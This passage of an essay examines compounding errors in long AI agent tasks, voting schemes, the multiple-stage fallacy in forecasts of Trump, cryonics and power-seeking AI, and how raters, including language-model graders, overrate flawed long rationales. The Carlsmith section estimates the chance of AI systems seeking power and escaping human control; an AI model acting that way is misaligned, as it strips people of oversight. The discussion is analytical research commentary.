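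If the hypothesis is correct, the length of task that an agent completes 80 percent of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third, of the length it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports ratios between a quarter and a sixth.

Those ratios suggest that the failure rate falls as the task goes on. When task length is measured in minutes instead of steps, they correspond to values of $k$ between 0.63 and 0.82. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Hamilton, who estimated $k$ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for humans. Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

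But Zhao shows that mixing easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, also flattens the combined curve, so a falling curve does not prove that the failure rate falls within any task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant but different rates, a standard fit gave $k = 0.53$.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. If tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty, an agent will tend to succeed every time at one task and fail every time at another. Zhao used this agreement between attempts to adjust for difficulty in METR's data. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling rate. In the stricter version, which compared only attempts made at different times, the rate seemed to rise for all five leading models in METR's older data and for three of five in the newer data.

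This reasoning assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. METR's data cannot confirm that, because they record only whether an agent finished a task, and each task has only one length.

### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao therefore built a task to test the assumption. The model receives a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplies the previous result by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. Every result is a single digit, so the numbers don't grow. The 24-step version of each problem is the first half of the 48-step version.

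In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, worked on 100 problems eight times at each length. Zhao scored every step.

| | 24-step version | 48-step version |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 steps all right | 697 of 800 (87%) | 573 of 800 (72%) |
| Whole chain right | 697 of 800 (87%) | at most 22% |

The 22 percent is an upper limit derived from another of Zhao's results. The share of runs with all 48 steps right was 49.5 percentage points below the chance that two runs of the same problem would both get the first 24 right. That chance is at most 71.6 percent, so the share is at most about 22 percent. When the model got the first 24 steps right, it therefore got the last 24 right no more than 31 percent of the time.

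The error rate therefore rose along the chain, and it was also higher on the same steps when the task was longer. In a second experiment, among runs that were still right at step 18, 1.8 percent went wrong in the next six steps when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4 percent when it continued to step 48. When Zhao supplied the right value at step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate returned to about that of a short task.

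Much of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. On Qwen3-8B, lengthening the lists while still asking for only 24 results lowered accuracy by 11.5 points. Also asking for more results made little difference. On a second model, gpt-oss-20b, Zhao found that accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 points when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. The longer lists accounted for about half of that drop. Even when the expressions were independent of one another, having to do 48 instead of 24 lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the first 24 by 3.6 points from an almost perfect score.

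Both models are small and the task is artificial, but the experiment shows that a step's reliability can depend on how much other material surrounds it, including material for later steps.

### Correcting errors along the way

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) removed both the long text and the earlier mistakes. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks, this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves. Leading models at the time usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), and beyond that their success rate dropped to zero. The paper's system solved the puzzle with just over a million moves and no errors.

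The system treats each move as a separate task. For each one, it makes a fresh call to a language model, giving it only the information needed for that move, and the model returns the move and the resulting position. The system repeats the call until one answer leads every other by a fixed number of votes. It also discards answers with warning signs such as faulty formatting, since these may indicate faulty reasoning.

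If a single call is right with probability $p$, and all wrong calls agree on the same wrong move, the right move wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k},$$

where $k$ is now the required lead. For calls that are right 99 percent of the time, and the 1,048,575 moves that twenty disks require, the formula gives:

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move | Expected wrong moves | Chance of no errors |
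|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes only a little over four calls per move on average. Voting on whole answers is much less effective than voting on each move, and Sinha and colleagues found that it barely increased the number of steps a model could chain together.

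Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. If 40 percent of calls give the right move and 60 percent agree on a wrong one, requiring a lead of four votes selects the right move just 16 percent of the time. Someone must also divide the task into small steps beforehand, and answers must match exactly to be counted together. Unlike puzzles, arguments in ordinary prose usually meet neither of these two conditions.

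Another way to correct errors is to check each step and try again if it fails the check. Liu and colleagues show that such a process completes $N$ steps correctly with a probability of at least

$$\big[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\big]^N.$$

Here $\rho$ is the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, $R$ is the number of attempts allowed per step, and $\alpha$ is the highest share of accepted results that are wrong. In their example of 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, each step is allowed twelve attempts, and 1 accepted result in 5,000 is wrong. The guarantee is then over 95 percent, and the chain takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. If 1 accepted result in 100 were wrong, the guarantee would fall to 36 percent, and more attempts would hardly raise it, because retrying removes only the errors that the check finds.

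There is less evidence about how well models correct themselves without such a system. METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and 32 by a newer model, and noticed that newer models were much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had failed. But Sinha and colleagues found that telling models to verify their answers did not fully solve self-conditioning. Self-correction may partly explain the unexpectedly high success rate in *APIFlow-Bench*, but errors that cluster in the same runs could also produce it.

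### Right answers from faulty chains

Many of these measurements score only the end of the chain, so they miss some earlier errors. Guo and colleagues apply the swaps that a model lists and check only the final position, so a model can misdescribe every position in between and still pass. Patil and colleagues accept any answer within half a percent of the correct one. If the correct answer is 100,000, they would still accept an answer that an early slip had changed by 400.

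In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues examined, 16 percent of the right answers rested on reasoning with an error in it. This share should rise with the length of the chain. If $P$ is the chance that a chain has no errors, and $r$ is the chance that a faulty one still reaches the right answer, the share of right answers that rest on faulty reasoning is

$$\frac{(1-P)\,r}{P + (1-P)\,r}.$$

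If $r$ is 22 percent, as in the physics sample, and each step is independently 99 percent reliable, the share is 5 percent for 20 steps and 28 percent for 100. If each step is 95 percent reliable, the share is 28 percent for 20 steps and 97 percent for 100. In practice, $r$ may well shrink as chains get longer, because a long chain can contain several errors.

If $r$ stays the same, accuracy on final answers levels off. A model with 95 percent step reliability would answer 22 percent of hundred-step problems correctly, but its reasoning would be flawless on fewer than 1 percent of them. Anyone who saw only the answers would conclude that the error rate falls along the chain. METR's automatic scoring of finished tasks could produce some of the same leveling off if an agent's mistakes do not always spoil its result.

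### Better steps and longer tasks

Assuming a small, constant risk of error at each step is therefore a reasonable first approximation over a limited range, but a poor basis for predicting much longer chains. Predictions based on error rates from short problems would have been too optimistic about long ones in Guo's puzzles and Zhao's lists, and far too pessimistic when there was a vote on every move.

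A failure rate that falls during a task would also have a drawback, because more of the risk would come at the start. On Ord's original hypothesis of a constant failure rate, the tasks that an agent completes 99 percent of the time are about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50 percent mark is 59 minutes, that is 51 seconds. If the failure rate instead falls with $k = 0.7$, it is only about 8 seconds.

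The error rate per step has dropped quickly from one generation of models to the next. METR found that the length of tasks leading agents can complete half the time doubled about every seven months. But people give better models longer tasks, which offsets some or all of the gain. A thousand steps at 99.9 percent reliability are about as likely to be free of error as twenty at 95 percent. A reader of the longer chain therefore has hardly any more reason to expect it to be flawless, and has fifty times as many steps to check.

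## The opposite error of multiplying guessed probabilities

Someone who has learned how quickly small risks compound can easily overcorrect. They list many stages on the way to an outcome, guess a middling probability for each, and multiply the guesses. The result is far too low because the guesses are wrong, even though the multiplication is correct. With enough stages, this method can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that then happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this mistake in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*.

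### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump no more than a 50 percent chance of surviving each stage, and 0.5⁶ is about 0.016, or roughly 2 percent.

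By late March 2016, Trump had survived the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at about 75 percent. Trump won the nomination.

Events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, so Trump's win doesn't prove Silver wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable in advance and objects mainly to the 25 percent. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so the probabilities for later stages should be higher.

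An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose Trump has a 10 percent chance of being a strong candidate, who passes each stage 95 percent of the time, and a 90 percent chance of being a weak one, who passes each stage 45 percent of the time. His chance of passing the first stage is then 50 percent. Each success makes it more likely that he is strong, so his chance of passing the next stage rises to 55 percent, then 62, 71, 79 and 86. Multiplying all six gives 8 percent, five times Silver's figure. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two is 68 percent, close to the market odds.

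Part of the gap between 25 and 75 percent may not have been an error, though. Traders in the markets knew how comfortably Trump had passed the early stages, while in August Silver could only average over the possibilities that he would pass them narrowly or easily.

Silver, however, mainly blamed the lack of a formal statistical model, as Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. The early percentages were just "subjective odds". He also denied that he had merely been unlucky, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

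In hindsight, Silver thought that 10 to 12 percent would have been a better starting figure. A commenter on the election forecaster Sam Wang's post *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016) explains that this figure came from six to eight comparable earlier candidates, all of whom had lost. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, the chance of success after $n$ failures is $1/(n+2)$, or 12.5 percent after six and 10 percent after eight. This calculation involves no stages. In the post, Wang calls the revision unconstructive because the new figure is high enough to reduce embarrassment while still being low enough to be credible.

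### Other routes and middling guesses

A staged estimate can also be too low because the outcome doesn't need every stage. Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that he didn't need the sixth, a fight at the convention. Removing that stage doubles Silver's figure, from 1.6 to 3.1 percent. The absolute error can be larger when the stages are more likely. Five stages at 80 percent each have a joint probability of 33 percent, but if the outcome still happens in a quarter of the cases where at least one stage fails, the outcome's probability is 50 percent.

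Finally, people avoid probabilities close to 1. If a project has twenty stages, each with a 99.5 percent chance of success, the whole project has a 90 percent chance. Someone who never goes above 90 percent for any stage would estimate 12 percent or less. Splitting a stage makes the underestimate worse. If someone divides an event with a 50 percent chance into four equally likely stages, each needs a probability of 84 percent. Guessing 70 percent for each, which sounds more modest, lowers the total to 24 percent. Yudkowsky notes that a skeptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

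Yudkowsky gives no data for this pull toward the middle, but the Basel marble experiment provides some. When the chance of drawing a solid marble from a box was 95 percent, students estimated it at only 83 percent on average. Multiplying that estimate would put the chance of drawing a solid marble from each of two such boxes at 69 percent instead of the correct 90 percent. For twenty boxes, it would give 2 percent instead of 36 percent.

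Knowing about biases can make people more vulnerable to this error. In late March 2016, the market price implied something like an 80 percent chance that Trump would get enough delegates and a 90 percent chance that he would then win at the convention. Without a market, those numbers would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read the research on overconfidence. Arbital adds that people who know about the conjunction fallacy may be more easily persuaded by arguments that break an event into stages.

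### Kaufman's cryonics estimate

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism is for Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, Kaufman (2011) was deciding whether to sign up for about $300 a year. He would have paid about $10,000 a year for guaranteed revival, so signing up was worthwhile only if the chance of revival was at least 1 in 33. He listed about thirty things that could go wrong, from botched paperwork to a future in which nobody wants to run his mind on a computer, and multiplied the chances of avoiding each one.

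A year later, Kaufman went through a list of 24 questions with other people on a bus. *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (Kaufman, 2012) gives the results for six people, including him. Their estimates of the chance of success ranged from 65 percent down to his own 1 in 1,500. A long list therefore doesn't always produce a tiny probability. The most hopeful person must have given each stage about a 98 percent chance of success on average.

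The biggest disagreement was over whether current freezing methods preserve enough of the brain. Kaufman gave this only a 5 percent chance, largely because a neuroscientist had argued that freezing irretrievably destroys details of the connections between brain cells. The other five gave it chances between 40 and 100 percent, with a median of 67 percent. If Kaufman had used that median, his total would have been about 1 in 110, so this one confident guess lowered his result by a factor of 13.

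Yudkowsky accused Kaufman of multiplying unconditional probabilities and ignoring other routes to revival. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that each guess was conditional on the earlier stages going well, as a footnote in his original post had explained. For example, his estimate of the chance that the cryonics company would fail assumed that society survived. He also saw no important alternative route, and put the chance of physically reviving the body rather than scanning the brain at less than 0.1 percent. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had set his threshold before building the model.

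He did concede one fault. His first version had several entries for "other" problems, which together gave a 75 percent chance of failure and so divided the result by four. He said he had fixed this in a later version.

But calling a guess conditional doesn't guarantee that it is. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that Kaufman gave only about a 3 percent chance that everything would go well up to the point of revival. If it did, one explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make someone more likely to develop a way to revive people. It is hard to adjust thirty guesses for surprises like that. Kaufman agreed that this was a weakness of the method and a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

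### Carlsmith's six premises

The same dispute arose over *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), in which Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power and escape human control would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He gave each of six premises a probability conditional on the earlier ones, and the product was about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

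In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares (2021) thought even 10 percent would be far too low and gave his own numbers. The company Good Judgment surveyed superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers.

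| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is feasible to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
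| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **69%** | **0.2%** |

Soares argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain will put each premise near 50 percent, whatever the question. The product then tends toward 1 in 2ⁿ for n premises, which is 1.6 percent for six premises and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent lies between those two figures.

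Carlsmith anticipated the objection and included a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which also gave about 5 percent. If the first result was low because it used more premises, this version should have come out higher. The match is only weak evidence against that explanation, because he already knew his first answer and had tried to keep the versions consistent.

Carlsmith also restated the argument positively, as a 95 percent chance that at least one premise is false. Soares objects that this is the same calculation turned around. He says a better check is to break survival into conditions that must all hold. For example, humanity might need at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50, 75 and 60 percent would get a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive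 without meeting all three conditions, so Soares's breakdown could also be ignoring other routes.

Carlsmith's remedy is to check how conjunctive a claim really is. A prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them does require several unlikely events. If one underlying factor drives several premises, it should become a premise itself. In Trump's case, that factor might be whether he is an effective campaigner, similar to the distinction between strong and weak candidates in the example above. Carlsmith was also considering a higher figure for his fifth premise, because AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage may well be able to do far worse. Raising it from 40 to 80 percent would double the total to about 10 percent.

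The number of premises seems to matter less than Soares fears, at least for someone on guard against the problem. He estimated 77 percent with three premises and 69 percent with six. That drop is small compared with the gap between his 69 percent and Carlsmith's 5 percent, which comes mostly from the third and fifth premises. Carlsmith said he was simply more optimistic than Soares about many separate questions, which would mean that they disagree more about AI than about method.

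### Is there a systematic bias?

Kaufman defends staged estimates as a common and useful tool. Businesses use them to predict how many people who see an offer will buy the product, and he says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. He also thinks listing the steps helps people avoid underestimating how much a plan involves. A commenter on one of Kaufman's Facebook posts, who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research project, recalled that the top forecasters there used the method "all the time".

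However, a business can measure how many customers complete each step, so its estimates are much safer than guesses about cryonics, and one person's recollection is not a study of accuracy. The evidence that multiplying guessed probabilities gives estimates that are too low is no better. Yudkowsky offers two examples, one that is famous because the forecast failed and one whose outcome nobody knows yet. Kaufman asked for more cases, both successes and failures, and they would be needed to settle the matter.

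Asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave a median of 1 percent, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. This gap isn't good evidence of a mistake, because the median of people's products can differ from the product of their medians even when nobody has made one. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives 10 and 100 percent, another gives 100 and 10, and the third gives 10 and 10. Their products are 10, 10 and 1 percent, so the median product is 10 percent. The median for each premise is also 10 percent, so multiplying the medians gives 1 percent, a tenth of the median product.

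Comparing each forecaster's product with the same person's direct estimate would avoid that problem, but it wouldn't show which of the two was wrong. The direct estimate could be too high, since people overestimated the probability of conjunctive events in the experiments with spinners and marbles.

### How the two errors fit together

In most of those experiments, people knew the component probabilities, or had good information about them, but combined them badly. In the multiple-stage fallacy, people combine the probabilities correctly but start from bad estimates. The same person can make both mistakes, as the Basel students did with the marbles.

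In the standard example of twenty steps at 95 percent each, someone who judges the chain as a whole and adjusts only halfway down from 95 percent arrives at 65 percent instead of 36. If that person then goes through the steps one by one and cautiously gives each 90 percent, the answer falls to 12 percent, which replaces the overestimate with an underestimate.

The new error grows with the number of steps. If the true reliability of each step is $p$ and the guess is $q$, the product over $n$ steps is off by a factor of $(q/p)^n$. Guessing 95 percent instead of 99 makes little difference for one step, but it cuts the result by more than half over twenty steps and by a factor of about 60 over a hundred.

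Suppose a reader goes through a twenty-step proof and, just to be careful, gives each step a 95 percent chance of being correct. The reader concludes that the proof has a 36 percent chance of being free of error. If steps in such proofs actually fail only once in 200 times, the chance is 90 percent. For a proof of a hundred steps, the two figures are 0.6 percent and 61 percent.

Giving every step a 95 percent chance of being correct assumes that about one step in twenty is wrong, which would mean about ten wrong steps across ten twenty-step proofs. Someone who has carefully checked ten similar proofs and found only one wrong step has good reason to use a higher number.

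The reader's doubt may also apply to the whole proof. A 5 percent chance of having misunderstood a definition that every step relies on should count once, not twenty times. If each of the twenty steps is otherwise 99.9 percent reliable, the chance of no error is 0.95 × 0.999²⁰, or 93 percent.

Raising every step's probability to 99.9 percent because the total looks too low would be as arbitrary as choosing 95 percent out of caution. Even ruling out a 5 percent error rate takes a fair amount of checking, because at that rate a reader who checked sixty independent steps would still find no error about one time in twenty.

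## The argument that raters overrate long rationales

Most people who rate a rationale don't multiply anything. They read it and give it a *whole-chain rating*, a single verdict without separate verdicts on the steps. A simple argument suggests that such ratings are too high:

1. A rationale supports its answer only if its load-bearing steps are right.
2. A rater who has read a step and found it plausible should keep some doubt about it.
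3. Raters judge the whole rationale by its typical step, or treat the steps they have accepted as certain.
4. Nothing else in the task corrects this.

If all this is true, ratings of whole chains are too high, and the excess grows with the length of the chain. Suppose that each step has a 95 percent chance of being right, given the steps before it. A rater who judges the whole chain by its typical step will rate it at 95 percent, whatever its length. The chance that the chain is sound is actually 77 percent for five steps, 36 percent for twenty and 0.6 percent for a hundred, so the rating is too high by 18, 59 and 94 percentage points. This comparison assumes that steps are equally reliable in long and short chains. If the steps in a long chain are more reliable, it can deserve a higher rating than a short one, as a hundred steps at 99.9 percent would compared with five steps at 95 percent.

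### What a high rating means

If a step that the answer depends on is faulty, the reasoning doesn't support the answer, even if the answer is right. But a rater may be judging something else, such as whether the answer is right or whether the approach would work after some repairs. A rating can be too high for one of these purposes and correct for another.

Even experts who are asked only about validity can disagree. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, had 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students check six short proofs. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes, but they split six to six on another proof, which involved the number *e*. One objected that she couldn't tell which definition of the exponential function the proof relied on. Another thought the proof was probably valid but left many assumptions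 unstated.

In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008), eight mathematicians thought aloud while checking proofs. One student's proof goes straight from "n × n = 3x" to "3 divides n". The inference is correct because 3 is prime, but the student doesn't mention that. Five of the eight rejected the proof, two accepted it and one couldn't decide. They were unsure whether the student's class had already covered the theorem that fills the gap.

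So a lenient rating can reflect a lenient standard instead of a misjudged probability. To test whether raters are overconfident, a researcher first has to specify the standard, for example that every step the conclusion depends on is present and true.

### The referees of the Kepler proof

Whether a 99 percent rating of a proof of the Kepler conjecture was too high depends on the standard used. The conjecture, from 1611, holds that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof made up of about 300 pages of text and long computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, who did much of their checking in a seminar that ran for three years. In 2002 their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was sound. They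 had found no errors, but they couldn't check every line of the code. Hales (2024) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they eventually became exhausted and quit.

Hales responded by starting a project to have computers check every inference. Rewriting the proof for this purpose revealed some faults. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) lists the errors in the published version. Most are minor, but one argument was incomplete. It claimed that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons without loss of generality, and completing it took substantial new mathematics.

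The project finished in 2014, after about twenty person-years of work. In *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report correcting hundreds of small errors along the way. The most significant was in the original proof of the main estimate, which had relied on the claim about polygons.

For 300 pages to have a 99 percent chance of containing no error, only about one page in 30,000 could be faulty. It was therefore far too optimistic to be 99 percent confident that every step was correct. The same confidence in the theorem or the general approach held up well, since the theorem is true and the new proof follows the same outline as the old one.

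We can't tell from the formal proof exactly how many errors the referees missed. Hales and his collaborators changed how the proof divides up space and replaced all the inequalities that the computers check, so they may have introduced some of the small errors while rewriting it. For the same reason, they do not claim to have verified the original proof.

The editors who published the papers reported that the assertions the referees checked were "essentially correct in every case tested". The referees still declined to certify the whole proof, because they knew how much of it they had not checked.

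### How much doubt should remain

A rater who checks a step such as 2 × (6 + 4) = 20 can be practically certain of it. But a doubt that is negligible for one step may matter over a hundred steps. How much raters should doubt a step depends on how often the steps they accept turn out to be wrong.

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of steps are wrong, and that a rater catches a share $c$ of the wrong ones and never rejects a right one. An accepted step is then right with probability

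$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon(1-c)}.$$

With 5 percent of steps wrong and errors independent, a rationale in which the rater has accepted every step is sound with these probabilities:

| Wrong steps that the rater catches | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| Half | 88% | 59% | 7% |
| Four in five | 95% | 81% | 35% |
| Nineteen in twenty | 99% | 95% | 77% |

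Careful reading therefore weakens the argument a great deal for chains of moderate length. A rater who catches nineteen errors in twenty can be nearly certain of a twenty-step rationale without being far wrong. For a hundred-step rationale, the same confidence is too high by more than 20 percentage points.

The experts in Weber's study, all mathematicians, read 225 assertions whose validity they could judge. They accepted 122 of them at once without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide on 6. In the other 77 cases they were unsure at first and then found a reason to accept the assertion. They constructed a rigorous proof in 15 of these cases, constructed an informal argument in 33 and relied on examples in 19. The remaining 10 reasons fit no category.

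Some of the examples were good evidence, because the mathematician could see why the same reasoning would work for any number. Others were weaker evidence. In six cases the mathematician had looked for a counterexample and not found one. In two, a single example was enough to convince the mathematician. One mathematician accepted a claim about $3^a + 1$ for every even number $a$ after trying $a = 2$.

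That claim was true, but a false claim can also hold for several examples. An invalid proof in Inglis and Alcock's study includes the false claim that every number leaving remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This holds for 5, 13 and 17 but fails for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. All the mathematicians rejected the proof, but only 55 percent of the students did.

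Weber suggests that his mathematicians may sometimes have wanted only a high probability that a step was valid before they read on. He didn't ask them how certain they were. If he is right, they had some doubt when they accepted those steps, and the question is how much of that doubt remained when they reached a verdict. Doubt is reasonable even about proofs that have passed review. Christian Greiffenhagen, who studied peer review at mathematics journals, notes that mathematicians know the published literature contains many mistakes.

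### From gambles to text

The evidence that people combine doubts badly comes mostly from experiments with spinners, marbles and short descriptions of events. Anchoring, averaging and belief rounding could all lead raters to overrate a rationale, but applying them to text is an inference. Unlike most people in the experiments, a rater isn't given probabilities and is looking for mistakes.

The lack of numbers could make the overrating worse. Raters always have to rely on their own beliefs, which is when people in the lake experiments neglected the less likely explanation.

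Looking for mistakes has the opposite effect, because a longer chain gives the rater more mistakes to find. Suppose a rater catches four in five wrong steps, rejects any rationale in which he finds an error, and treats the rest as certainly sound. He accepts 44 percent of twenty-step rationales, when 36 percent are sound, and 1.7 percent of hundred-step rationales, when 0.6 percent are sound. His average rating is therefore 8 percentage points too high at twenty steps but only about 1 point too high at a hundred, even though he never multiplies the probabilities of the steps.

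So the argument can establish that the share of faulty rationales among those the rater accepts grows with length, from 19 percent at twenty steps to 65 percent at a hundred. The excess averaged over all rationales need not grow, but someone who uses only the accepted ones still has good reason to worry about length.

### How people read long arguments

Most of Weber's mathematicians checked the structure of a proof first and then went through it line by line. Several said they skimmed the whole text first. The eye movements that Inglis and Alcock recorded don't fit that description. On average, their mathematicians first looked at the last line of a proof halfway through their reading time, and the students two-thirds of the way through. Someone who began by skimming would have reached it much sooner. These proofs were short, but Inglis and Alcock found no evidence of skimming in research-level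 papers either (*Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, 2018).

The mathematicians looked from one line to another about 50 percent more often than the students did, mostly going back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the proof with the false claim about remainders, they did this most where a line needed a justification that the text left out. They seem to have been checking whether each line followed from the one before.

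This is good practice for finding a faulty step, but it doesn't show how a reader combines many small doubts into one verdict, because two people can look at the same lines for the same time and combine their doubts differently. Being told to check a proof also doesn't seem to change much about how people read it. Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences in reading behaviour between people assessing a proof and people trying to understand one.

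Weber's interviews do contain some evidence that doubts carry over to the verdict. Four of the eight mathematicians couldn't determine whether one assertion in a published proof was justified. Three of them then declined to judge the proof, and the fourth called it "probably valid" and wanted more time, so none of them had treated the doubtful step as certain. But this was a single step that they had noticed and couldn't resolve. There is no comparable evidence about what happened to any slight doubts about the assertions they accepted at once.

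Raters may read less carefully when they have no proof to check line by line. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied how three academics in communication research rated four chatbots' answers to 23 questions over three rounds. The evaluators had separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and consistency, but they often confused these and seem to have scored an overall impression. They skimmed for key terms, and when an answer was fluent they tended to fill gaps and smooth over contradictions. They liked long answers with many references, even when the references were poor.

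In the third round, some questions were about things that don't exist, such as the changes made by a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported the problem.

Three evaluators are too few to establish how common this is, and two analysts from the same research team interpreted their comments. The chatbot answers also weren't chains of reasoning in which each step depends on earlier ones. Oliveira and colleagues do cite Steyvers and colleagues, who found that longer answers raised users' confidence even when they were less accurate.

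If raters form an overall impression of this kind, they neither average the steps nor multiply rounded beliefs, so the third premise is false as stated. But the argument only needs a weaker premise, that ratings fall more slowly with length than the chance that the chain is sound. Ratings based on fluency would easily meet that condition, and a rater who is impressed by length would give longer chains higher ratings.

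#### A direct test

A direct test would ask raters how confident they are in each step of a rationale and then in the whole. Weber didn't ask for confidence in the steps. Inglis and Alcock asked people to rate their certainty from 0 to 4, but only for their verdict on each proof. The study in which physicians estimated two-stage medical outcomes came closer, since they judged both the stages and the whole, but it gave them no argument to read.

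The wording of the question would matter. A rater who gives 95 percent to each of twenty steps and 95 percent to the whole may be consistent if she thinks the errors all fall in the same few rationales. The researcher should therefore ask how likely each step is to be right *if the earlier ones are*. The rater's confidence in the whole should equal the product of those answers.

The researcher would also need to know which rationales are sound. If a rater gives each step too low a probability, as in the multiple-stage fallacy, the product of those probabilities will also be too low. A higher rating for the whole rationale would then contradict her answers about the steps but could still be correct.

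### When the rater knows the answer

A rater who knows the right answer, or can work it out, can use it to correct an inflated rating. In the standard example, if lucky answers are as common as in the physics sample, about 50 rationales in 100 reach the right answer, and 36 of those are sound. A rater who accepts only those 50 does much better than one who accepts all 100, but knowing the answer doesn't help the rater find the 14 faulty rationales among those 50.

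It may even make them harder to find. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested graders on solutions to mathematics problems that had the right answer but flawed reasoning. They made these flawed solutions in four ways:

- They deleted an essential step.
- They put the steps in random order.
- They removed a fact from the question, so that the solution relied on information it had no right to use.
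- They had a language model write a circular argument for the correct answer.

Nine language models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions and examples explaining what counted as a flaw. Any grade below 3 for a flawed solution counted as correct. For comparison, 195 American adults solved and graded problems from the easier part of the collection.

| Task | Language models | People |
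|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 94.7% or more correct | 80.8% correct |
| Grading sound solutions | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Grading flawed solutions with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Grading flawed solutions with the right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

In the last row, OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, has the lowest score and Claude Fable 5 has the highest. Knowing the correct answer helped the models very effectively catch solutions that ended in a wrong answer. But even the best model gave full marks to about one in six flawed solutions that ended in the right answer.

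The models' written reasoning suggests why. They often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answer matched, and then overlooked the flaw or excused it. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The student asserts that there must be 20 trucks by a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", without deriving the number. GPT-6 Astra did go through this solution step by step, but it credited the student with reasoning equivalent to *t* + 2*t* = 60 that the student never gave, and awarded full marks. It filled a gap in the argument before grading it, as the evaluators did with chatbot answers.

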